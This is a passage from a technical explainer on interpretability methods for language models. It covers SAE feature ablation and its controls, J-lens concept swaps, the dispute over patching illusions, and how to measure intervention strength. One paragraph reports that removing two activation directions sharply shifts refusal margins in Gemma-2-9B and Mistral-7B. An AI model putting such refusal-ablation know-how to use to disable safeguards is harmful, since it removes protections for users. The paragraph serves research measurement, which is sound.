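Replacing a feature with the best constant, like replacing it with its mean, changes nothing if the feature has the same value on every tested prompt. Both methods can therefore miss a feature that the model needs equally on every prompt, such as one that signals that the task is to copy a word. Zero ablation can detect that feature, but controls then have to show that the zero itself did not cause the damage.

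### Controls

The simplest control removes a random direction, but this is a weak test because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, where activations have 4,096 entries, the projection is typically only 1/64 of the activation's length. Removing so little will rarely harm a model, so a comparison with random directions may only show that a large change has more effect than a small one.

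A matched-norm control corrects for this by making the random change as long as the targeted one. In the first example above, ablating $v$ subtracted a vector of length 2.6, so the control would add a random vector of the same length. However, the ablation shortens the activation from 5.92 to 5.31, while adding a vector at right angles lengthens it to 6.46. Since the model rescales the residual stream before using it, the ablation slightly strengthens everything that remains, and the addition slightly weakens it.

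Researchers using SAEs can instead remove, as controls, other features from the same dictionary that are active about as often and as strongly. These controls match the size of the change and also remove something the model represents. Most control features chosen at random will be inactive on the tested prompts, leaving nothing to subtract.

The strictest controls intervene on a closely related concept. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Ablating the vector for "France" in the early workspace layers made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake. Inhibiting the vector for another concept in the same category by the same amount had a clearly smaller effect. A control that used a random direction could not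 have ruled out that any disturbance to the model's representation of countries would cause the mistake.

### Removing one feature at a time

Features that respond to a single word are convenient to test because there is little doubt about what they represent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these features in seven combinations of a language model and a set of SAEs, covering 208 layers. They ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, subtracted each feature's contribution wherever the feature was active, and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's own word. As controls, they used random features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

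In 178 of the 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the logit of their word significantly more than removing control features did. The researchers had picked features whose directions resemble the word's input embedding, the model's first vector representation of the word, and this resemblance alone might have produced the effect. So they also compared the features with controls that resembled the embedding about as closely, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

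Cho and colleagues measured something closer to a feature's contribution than to its necessity, though they describe the features as causally necessary. A layer could count as significant without any behaviour failing. For content nouns, the most common category, ablation lowered the logit by only 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6%. Only 13% of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1. The features for numbers and digits had a larger effect, with an average drop of 0.522. The effect also grew with depth. On Gemma-2-2B with one family of SAEs, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last.

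A study of an image classifier shows even more clearly that a feature can contribute measurably to an answer even when removing it leaves the answer unchanged. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained an SAE on its final stage, where the network represents an image as a grid of 49 patches. Sharma selected eight features that seemed to represent recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 patches where it was most active.

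| Change | Average drop in the right class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed at one patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature removed at all 49 patches | 0.098 | 0% |
| Random feature removed at all 49 patches | 0.000 | 0% |
| Image blurred around the feature's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Image blurred around a random patch | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Blurring the three-by-three region of patches around the feature's patch changed many more predictions than blurring a region of the same size elsewhere, so the features do point to parts of the image that the classifier relies on. But no prediction changed when Sharma removed a feature itself, even from the whole grid.

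Sharma suggests that the evidence for each class is spread over many features and patches. The SAE's position supports this explanation. After the final stage, the network only averages the patches and classifies the result, so no later stage can repair the damage from ablation, as later layers can in a language model. Other features must already have held enough evidence for the right answer.

The random-feature control is weaker evidence than it seems. Because the SAE is sparse, a randomly chosen feature was probably inactive on most of the images, and removing it there would have changed nothing, regardless of what it represented. A feature that was equally active on the same images would have been a better comparison.

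### Removing a set of features

If several features share a function, removing them together is a better test of whether the model needs them. Hoang and colleagues did this for in-context learning, in which the prompt supplies the rule the model has to follow. In one task, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. In another, the prompt assigns labels to arbitrary groups of words. A third uses invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and a fourth gives examples of translation. They tested Gemma-2-2B, using only examples that it answered correctly.

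For each task, they searched three SAEs trained on the same layer for features that were active on at least 90% of the task's examples, whatever words the examples contained. The SAEs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features low. The ReLU version penalises activity during training, while TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK limit how many features can be active. They found between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and SAE.

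The researchers then removed each set of selected features at the last position of the prompt. As controls, they removed 20 other sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features were active. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the accuracy after removing the selected features, and the second is the average accuracy after removing a control set. Without ablation, accuracy was 100% by construction.

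| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 95.7 / 98.3 | 65.1 / 95.7 | 64.3 / 95.8 |
| Applying a label | 76.5 / 93.4 | 18.4 / 93.6 | 19.9 / 94.7 |
| Invented categories | 71.3 / 94.4 | 47.1 / 95.7 | 17.9 / 92.1 |
| Translation | 89.9 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 98.2 | 66.0 / 97.5 |

Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and in every one it fell further than under the controls. These drops are much stronger evidence of necessity than a small change in a logit, because the model often stopped giving the right answer. The controls make general damage an unlikely explanation, since removing equally active features seldom lowered accuracy by more than a few points.

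The result applies only to each set as a whole, since some features in a set may contribute nothing and others may be necessary only when the rest are missing. The result also depends on using zero as the replacement value. Mean ablation would probably have had a smaller effect, because the selected features are active on nearly every example of a task, and their averages over those examples would have preserved much of what the examples have in common.

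Hoang and colleagues also examined how removing one feature changes the logits in many different contexts. Although the subtracted vector always points in the same direction, the direction of the resulting change in the logits usually varies with the context. For features involved in following the prompt's rule, the changes were mostly scattered, as one would expect if these features help to copy whatever word the prompt contains. Removing features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects, though usually still in several directions. An experiment that tracks the logit of one fixed word could therefore miss most of a copying feature's influence.

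### The same model with a different dictionary

The copying results suggest that the effect of an ablation can depend on how well the chosen features capture what the model is doing. The three SAEs supplied five, five and four features, and removing them left accuracies of 95.7%, 65.1% and 64.3%. The drop was probably smaller with the five ReLU features because they captured less of the model's computation. The difference can't reflect how much the model needs that layer for copying, because the model, layer and task were the same each time.

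Cho and colleagues found a similar contrast between families of SAEs trained and published by different groups. After removing a single-token feature, they used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation directly by the unembedding matrix, to find the rank of the feature's word. They counted the word as recovered if its average rank was no worse than about twice what it had been before the removal. With LlamaScope SAEs, 96–98% of words recovered, compared with 62–71% on two models and 91% on a third with GemmaScope SAEs.

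Self-repair can't explain this recovery, because the researchers measured it at the layer of the ablation, before any later layer could compensate. The rest of the activation must still have promoted the word. This is compatible with the significant drops in logits, since a word's logit can fall slightly without lowering the word's rank.

The difference could come from the SAEs or from the models, because the study changed both together. It used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and GemmaScope only on Google's Gemma models. Two comparisons on Gemma models avoid this problem. Cho and colleagues matched 627 features from two SAE families by the word they represent, and found that removing the BatchTopK features disturbed later layers more than removing the GemmaScope ones. The two families use different activation functions, which determine which features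 count as active. But when the researchers varied the activation function while keeping the layer and SAE size fixed, the difference reversed. So the choice of SAE affects the result even on a single model, but the activation function alone does not explain how. The training data and other parts of the training recipe remain possible causes.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) isolated the effect of the dictionary more completely by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point of training. Li used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn pictures into vectors. Li matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one by how closely their directions agreed, then ablated each sampled feature and its match separately and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. The second ablation counted as reproducing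 the first if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first change.

In three settings with 2,560 pairs each, this was true of 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs. It was never true when Li shuffled the pairs or matched features to an SAE with random directions, so the successes were not due to chance. Even in the best setting, 30% of ablations had no equivalent in the second SAE. Combining several features of the second SAE hardly helped, which suggests that most of the missing features had not been split into parts.

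Similar directions were not enough. In the setting with the fewest successes, 512 pairs were closely aligned, both in the directions they add to the activation and in those they respond to, and 208 of these still failed. The reason is that two features can point the same way and be active on different parts of an image. Li measures the relative difference between what the two ablations subtract as

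$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two directions (1 if they are identical), $\rho$ measures how similar their patterns of activity are, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features have identical directions and equal strengths but $\rho$ is 0.8, the result is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. This exceeds 0.25, the limit that corresponds to half the size of the original change, so the second ablation should fail to reproduce the first.

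Li proposed this rule after seeing the main results, but on new images it wrongly predicted only 27 to 42 of the 2,560 outcomes in each setting. Thus, how similar the encoder's outputs were usually depended on how similar the subtractions were. Almost all of the disagreement between SAEs came from what they subtracted. Li did not test language models, for which the percentages may be different.

A dictionary can even contain the right direction and still give a null result. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a tiny network whose true features were known. In the better of two SAEs, all 22 features that the network represented well had a close match in the dictionary. Two of the matching directions were almost perfectly aligned with their true features, apart from sign, but never became active when those features were present. Ablating them therefore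 did nothing.

This happened because the network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned only one direction for each line, and its values can't be negative. The SAE value is near 2 when the projection is 2 (one feature), but 0 when the projection is −2 (the opposite feature), which leaves nothing to subtract. Projecting out the direction would remove the component in both cases, so the two ablation methods would give different answers about whether the network uses the feature.

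Bal then looked for 83 concepts in a published GPT-2 small SAE. Only seven had a closely matching feature, and one of those features was inactive when its concept was present. The sample is too small to estimate how common this problem is in real models, but it is easy to check for. Before drawing any conclusion from removing a feature, researchers can report how often it was active on the tested prompts.

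The choice of direction matters just as much without an SAE. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with two older ways of finding a direction for a word. The logit lens uses the word's row of the unembedding matrix at every layer. The tuned lens adds a linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. On prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as "spider" in the question about legs, the researchers projected out each method's direction for the intermediate word. They measured the effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the output probabilities stay the same and grows the more they change.

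On these multi-step prompts, ablating the J-lens direction shifted the output about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Even J-lens vectors computed from ten prompts outperformed both alternatives. Someone using the older directions might therefore have underestimated how much the model depended on the intermediate step.

The larger effect may arise because the J-lens direction is closer to the one the model uses, or only because the activation has a larger component along it, so that ablating it subtracts more. KL divergence alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it increases with any change in the output. Swap experiments favour the first. Exchanging concepts along J-lens directions also produced the specific answer implied by the new concept more often, which a larger disturbance alone would not be expected to do.

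### What depends on the model and what depends on the dictionary

The SAE's dictionary determines the direction and length of the vectors to subtract, the positions where they apply, and the name given to the removed feature. Once those vectors and positions are fixed, the effect on the output depends only on the model and the prompt, so anyone could repeat the ablation without the SAE.

A positive result with good controls is therefore evidence about the model even if the dictionary is flawed. Removing the TopK features stopped Gemma-2-2B from applying labels correctly, so the removal took away something the model needed for that task. That SAE splits it into nine features, but the result doesn't establish that number, because another SAE may divide the same activity differently.

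Null results depend more heavily on the dictionary. An ablation can have no effect because the model doesn't use the concept, because the feature was inactive, because other features contained the same information, or because the SAE left that information in its reconstruction error. The length of the subtracted vector helps separate these cases. If it was close to zero, the experiment hardly tested the model. If it was large, the next step is to project out the feature's direction or repeat the test with an independently trained dictionary. If the behaviour still doesn't change, it is more likely that the model can do without that part of the activation.

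## How an activation swap exchanges one concept for another, and what the result shows

If ablating "spider" stops a model from answering "8" when asked how many legs the animal has, the model may have lost a concept it needed, or the ablation may have damaged it in some other way. A swap tests a more specific prediction. If the model gives the number of legs of whatever animal its activations represent, replacing "spider" with "ant" should make it answer "6".

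### Copying activations between prompts

The simplest kind of swap, called activation patching, copies a whole activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of that component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

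A swap is more informative when the researcher copies only some of a layer's token positions. If the prompts have the same number of tokens and the researcher copies every position, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the Eiffel Tower prompt. The model is then certain to answer "Paris", so the researcher learns nothing about where the information is. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used pairs of film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In an early layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, copying the activation of either word alone moved the model's verdict on the film about half as far as copying the whole layer.

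Even at a single position, an activation contains much more than the location of a landmark. To test one concept, researchers can copy only the projection onto one direction. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on the two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ keeps its value from prompt B.

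### Exchanging two concepts within one activation

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a swap that needs no second prompt. It measures how much of two concepts the activation already contains and exchanges the two amounts. Let $v_s$ be the J-lens vector for the source concept, such as "spider", and $v_t$ the vector for the target, such as "ant". With these as the columns of a matrix $V$, the swap is

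$$V = [v_s\;\; v_t], \qquad c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ contains the two amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The factor $\alpha$ is normally 1, and setting it to 2 doubles the change.

For example, let $v_s$ = (1, 0, 0), $v_t$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $h$ = (3, 1, 5). Only the target vector has a second entry, so its amount must be 1/0.8 = 1.25. This contributes 0.75 to the first entry, which leaves 2.25 for the source vector, so $c$ = (2.25, 1.25). Exchanging the amounts takes away 1 unit of the source vector and adds 1 unit of the target vector:

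$$h' = (3, 1, 5) - (1, 0, 0) + (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 1.8, 5)$$

The third entry stays at 5 because neither vector extends in that direction.

The swap uses the pseudoinverse because the vectors overlap. It changes the projections of $h$ on the source and target from 3 and 2.6 to 2.6 and 3. If we had instead treated the projections as the amounts and moved 0.4 units from the source vector to the target, the result would be (2.84, 1.32, 5), with projections of 2.84 and 2.76, so the two values would not have been exchanged. Even the correct swap, like an ablation, can disturb concepts that it does not target. In this example, it would raise a third concept along (0, 1, 0) from 1 to 1.8.

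### Swaps on two-step questions

In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token position changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6". This case alone is weak evidence, because "6" is a likely second guess if the model no longer represents the animal. Other examples are harder to explain that way. The model normally completes the couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light", again at every token position, changed the ending to "morning light", so the swap also affected the word before the rhyme. When a prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

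Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step. They swapped the concept for that step with another chosen at random from the same category, and counted a success only if the model's top answer was the one implied by the replacement. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these rates, because it would rarely produce the one answer that fits a randomly chosen concept.

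Ablating "spider" can show that the answer depends on something along that direction, but a series of successful swaps also shows that the model uses it as the identity of an animal. Swaps also avoid the need to find an uninformative replacement value, because the replacement is meant to carry information.

A successful swap does not establish that the original concept is causally necessary. The swap both removes "spider" and adds "ant", and the addition alone may change the answer. Suppose "8" has a logit of 5 and "6" has a logit of 3, and the swap raises the logit of "6" to 6 without lowering that of "8". The answer changes to "6", although it would have stayed "8" if only "spider" had been removed, because some other part of the model supports "8". Ruling this out also requires an ablation that removes "spider" without adding "ant".

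### Whether the vector already contains the answer

The J-lens vector for "spider" may overlap with the one for "8", since the two words often occur in similar contexts. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also remove some "8" and add some "6". In that case the swap would edit the answer directly, and the result would not be evidence of an intermediate step.

Gurnee and colleagues answer this objection by comparing the layers at which different swaps work. In the trials that succeeded on Sonnet 4.5, they also swapped the answers, "8" for "6", and applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers. If the "spider" swap worked only through a hidden "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the swap of the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17% earlier. The model therefore probably uses the concept before it has worked out the answer, although a small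 overlap could still contribute to the effect.

An experiment on arithmetic gives a second and perhaps better reply. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. The researchers inserted the same number, 63, in place of different intermediate results:

| Swap | Answer it favours | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 replaced with 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 replaced with 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
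| "doubled" replaced with "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

Each swap made the implied answer the model's top prediction. A fixed trace of an answer inside the vector for 63 can't easily explain why the model answers 70 in one case and 133 in the other. The later layers must use 63 differently depending on which number it replaced. The experiment used a single prompt, but it tests the objection more directly than the timing does.

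### Swaps that have no effect

The clearest null results come from the experiment described earlier on eight passages in languages such as Spanish. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" did not change the language that Sonnet 4.5 wrote in. It did change the language that the model named and the answers it had to derive from the language, such as the word for "hello" (from "Hola" to "Bonjour") and the currency before the euro (from the peseta to the franc).

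This null result is stronger than most because the experiment includes a positive control. The same swap works on the same passages when the question is different, so a wrong vector or too small a change can't explain the failure. The model must identify Spanish in some other way when it continues the text. That isn't surprising, since the researchers swapped the vectors only at the question's tokens, and the model could still use the Spanish words in the passage.

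A similar experiment used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length. When asked how long a line was, the model gave a number such as 46, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The swap also changed the model's answer from "F" to "S" when it was asked for the first letter of the number. But when the model continued the passage, it still broke the line in the same place. The swap had almost nothing to replace during ordinary continuation, because number words were nearly absent from the J-lens readout. The model kept count in some form that the J-lens does not detect, whereas in the language experiment the concept was present but the model did not use it for writing.

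The formula explains why a weakly represented concept is hard to swap. If both amounts in $c$ are close to zero, exchanging them leaves the activation almost unchanged, just as subtracting an inactive SAE feature does. Gurnee and colleagues saw this when they applied the same swap to many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China", for instance, should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 combinations of a swap and a question, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases and number-word swaps in none of 48. The strength of the original concept before the swap predicted success well.

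The failures with number words seem to conflict with the arithmetic results. The difference may arise because the model reads a number in the prompt from the token itself, while a number it has computed is available only in its later activations. The arithmetic prompt partly fits this explanation. Swapping its 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, but swapping its 7 had some. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or merely represents them along directions other than the J-lens vectors for the number words.

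Some swaps fail because the concept has no J-lens vector of its own. "Tchaikovsky" is more than one token, and exchanging the vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. The researchers then built a direction for each full name from the model's average activation just before it would output that name. Swapping these directions changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". A swap may therefore fail because of a limit of the lens, even when the model uses the concept.

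### Splitting a concept and clamping part of it

J-lens vectors capture only part of how a model represents a concept, so a successful swap doesn't show whether the rest matters too. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by building a second direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that imply the same concept through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split this direction into its best approximation by a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder.

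In another version, the model thinks of an item from a category, such as sports, and then names it. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance here, and the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A trial counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Success on 90 two-step questions | Success when naming an item |
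|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the direction | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part clamped | 6% | 0% |

The J-space part had much more effect than its share of the variance would suggest. But swapping the remainder still changed 28% of the answers to two-step questions. This could be because later layers use the remainder directly, or because they detect "ant" in it and write "ant" into the J-space, from which the model then works out the answer.

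Clamping separates these possibilities. The researchers swapped the remainder again while holding the concept's J-space amounts at their values from the undisturbed run. Later layers could still react to the new remainder but could no longer change the concept's J-space representation. This is the mediation test defined earlier, with the J-space as the suspected mediator. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space.

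The 6% that is left may understate the strength of the direct route. Clamping keeps "spider" in the J-space at its normal strength while the remainder represents "ant", so the two compete. The J-space nearly always prevails, but this result doesn't show how much effect the remainder could have if the J-space contained neither animal. Testing that would require ablating the concept from the J-space and then swapping the remainder.

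### Components that do not transfer to another prompt

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without carrying anything that works in another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The study looked for four kinds of evidence about a head:

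- Removing the head harms one type of task more than others.
- A simple classifier can read from the head's activation which task the prompt requires.
- Putting the head's original activation back, after ablation and in the same prompt, repairs most of the damage.
- Copying the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

Qwen2.5-7B's arithmetic with clock times shows that the last test can fail when the others succeed. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less likely. On other tasks the drop was at most 0.486. For the most important of the five heads, restoring its activation on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

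Quirke then copied this head's activation from a prompt that asked the model to add times into one that asked it to subtract them. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209. It rose by more, 1.338, in a control where the copied activation came from a prompt with the same computation, so the head was probably carrying general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. The head is also in the model's first layer, where activations hold little beyond the identity of the tokens, so it is unlikely to hold a finished instruction.

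In the study, restoring the prompt activations repaired at least 70% of the damage for eight heads or sets of heads, but none of them passed the transfer test. In some cases the copied activation had almost no effect, and in others the controls changed the answer just as much. The ablation results still show that the model needed those heads, but the failed transfers undermine the further claim that a head stores "addition" in a form that the rest of the model can use anywhere.

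The failures may also reflect limits of the method. As a positive control, Quirke took a direction known to represent a task and added it to prompts that left the task unclear, which raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Copying an activation between two clear prompts also requires overriding the task the prompt specifies. In a small purpose-built network, an override worked in one of three training runs, and the other two runs had not formed a compact state to transfer. The full set of transfer controls also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. These results therefore show only that the tested heads did not supply a transferable representation of the operation, and the models may still have one.

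J-lens swaps do better on this kind of test, at least for some concepts. The swap from "France" to "China" uses the same two vectors for every question, and it usually overrides a prompt that names France. The swap from "doubled" to "tripled" changed an operation as well as a number. But these swaps changed the residual stream, which combines the output of many heads, and the models were much more capable. J-lens vectors are also averages over a thousand prompts, so they should favour whatever works in many contexts.

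### Waking a dormant pathway

A more fundamental objection is that a swap can succeed by creating a route to the answer that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that takes a number $x$, stores it in three hidden units as $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third unit plus twice the second. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero, so the output is always $x$ and comes from the third unit. The first unit also contains $x$ but has no connection to the output.

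Suppose the input is 1 and we copy values from a run where it is 5. Copying along the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Suppose we instead copy along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The projection of (5, 0, 5) on this direction exceeds that of (1, 0, 1) by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds 2 to each of the two units. The result is (3, 2, 1), which also gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although neither of the patched units normally affects the output. The patch reads the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and writes it into the second, which is normally zero.

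An ablation can give a misleading result in the same way. With an input of 5, projecting out the combined direction turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 0. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the direction is causally necessary.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the intended effect on the output. The intended effect was to make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They trained one direction inside an MLP block that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream after the same layer. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference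 between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers copied | Inside the MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

At least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP block can't affect the block's output, and the trained direction relied heavily on them. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect. Copying the whole activation even helped the model slightly. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such a patch can succeed without reflecting anything the model has learned.

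The direction in the residual stream kept much more of its effect. Every direction there connects to some later component, so the researchers removed only the part that three important attention heads cannot use to decide where to attend, and the effect barely changed. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because all the information at a position has to pass through it.

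Some of the developers of DAS dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They say that the findings are ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units, and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They point out that the patch inside the MLP block made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they take to mean that DAS failed to find anything there. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference important for a single component, because several components usually contribute to the same answer.

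Wu and colleagues also apply the test for disconnected parts to the three-unit network. They calculate that the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the number, keeps only 20% of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, so the test would reject a correct explanation. But this figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shortened. If we rescale it to length 1, as a patch along a direction requires, the full effect returns. The same happens with the misleading direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can be unreliable, but for a different reason than the one they give. Copying the whole MLP activation in GPT-2 small is better evidence because it doesn't depend on dividing a direction into parts.

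Tanyel and Ayvaz generalize that comparison by proving that the effects of copying an activation's orthogonal parts add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. If the approximation holds in GPT-2 small, the rest of the MLP activation had an opposite effect of about 55 percentage points. Even the trained direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful, had an effect about 17 points larger than that of the whole activation.

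Most of this excess seems to come from how researchers train the direction. The usual DAS objective rewards ever larger effects, so training favours directions that can be swapped without also transferring whatever would oppose their effect. On the film reviews, directions trained this way at the last state before the output moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's verdict three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the directions came close to doing so across fourteen models. They recommend whole-activation patching as the reference for any trained direction, because it involves no training and transfers only what the network itself computed.

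J-lens swaps are less exposed to both problems. Nobody trains the vectors to make swaps succeed, and the vectors can't contain a fully disconnected part. If a direction never affects the final residual stream, its derivative is zero on every prompt, so every J-lens vector is at right angles to it. But the vectors are averages over prompts, and a direction that affects the output on many prompts may have no effect on the one being tested. A swap could therefore activate a pathway that the model would not otherwise have used on that prompt. A useful check would be to copy whole activations from a prompt about an ant into the one about the spider. If the J-lens swap shifted the answer more than this copying did, the excess would not be evidence of how the model normally counts legs.

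## What makes an intervention strong or weak

An ablation or swap can be too weak to reveal that a model uses a feature, or so strong that it changes the output whether or not the model uses it. The effect depends on the coefficient $\alpha$, which researchers often give as the only measure of strength, and on how many directions they change, in how many layers and at how many token positions.

### Coefficient, directions, layers and positions

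The coefficient $\alpha$ has a different meaning in each kind of experiment. In steering, it scales the direction $v$ that is added to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. In a swap, it multiplies the exchange between two concepts. In an ablation, it can be the share of the projection removed, so 1 removes all of it and 0.5 removes half.

The number of directions removed can greatly change an intervention's effect, even at a fixed coefficient. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied five categories of request that chat models tend to refuse, such as deception and copyright infringement. For each category, they measured how activations differed between prompts that told the model to comply and prompts that told it to refuse, and found the two directions along which these differences varied most. They then removed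 these directions and measured the change in the refusal margin, the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". In one test on Gemma-2-9B with complete removal ($\alpha = 1$), removing a single direction changed the margin on the target category by 0.14, while removing two directions at the same layer changed it by 3.26.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Averaged over the five categories, removing two directions from Gemma-2-9B changed the margin by 0.98 at the twelfth layer from the output and by 8.10 at the fourth. In Mistral-7B, the change was larger at the twelfth layer from the output (4.27) than at the fourth (1.02).

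Covering more layers strengthens steering and ablation for different reasons. If a program adds the same vector of length 2 at each of five layers, and nothing in between counteracts it, the residual stream shifts by a total length of 10. Projecting out a direction five times does no more than projecting it out once, unless some layer writes the direction back in between. Ablating across more layers is stronger because it also removes what later layers write back, including some of the self-repair. The light, medium and heavy ablations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* differ only in the range of layers they cover.

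Token positions matter because later layers can copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a researcher removes "spider" only at the last token, the concept may still be present at "webs", and an attention head in a later layer can copy it back to the last token.

Two experiments with a coefficient of 1 can differ greatly in how much they remove. One may remove a single direction at one layer and one position, while another may remove ten directions at each of 12 layers and 50 positions, for a total of 6,000 removals.

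### Three units for the coefficient

A steering coefficient means little without its unit, even when the directions, layers and positions are fixed. Suppose a typical activation has length 100, the direction vector has length 20 as computed, and the activation's projection on this direction typically varies by 4 from prompt to prompt.

| Unit | What a coefficient of 1 adds | Length in the example |
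|---|---|---|
| Raw | The direction vector as computed | 20 |
| Fraction of the activation's norm | A vector as long as the activation | 100 |
| Multiple of natural variation | One typical deviation along the direction | 4 |

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) had to choose between raw units and units of the activation's norm (its length). Zhou looked for a representation of fear in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, in order to make it more cautious when it judges earthquake damage to buildings. Zhou computed the direction by subtracting the model's average activation on neutral scenes from its average on frightening ones. In raw units, a coefficient of 1 adds exactly this difference. In the three layers concerned, activations had average norms of about 244 to 391, while the directions had norms of 33 to 59, so a coefficient of 1 would have added about seven times as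 much in units of the activation's norm. Zhou expected the larger unit to produce degenerate text and used raw units. The final coefficient, 0.5, adds about 7% of the activation's norm.

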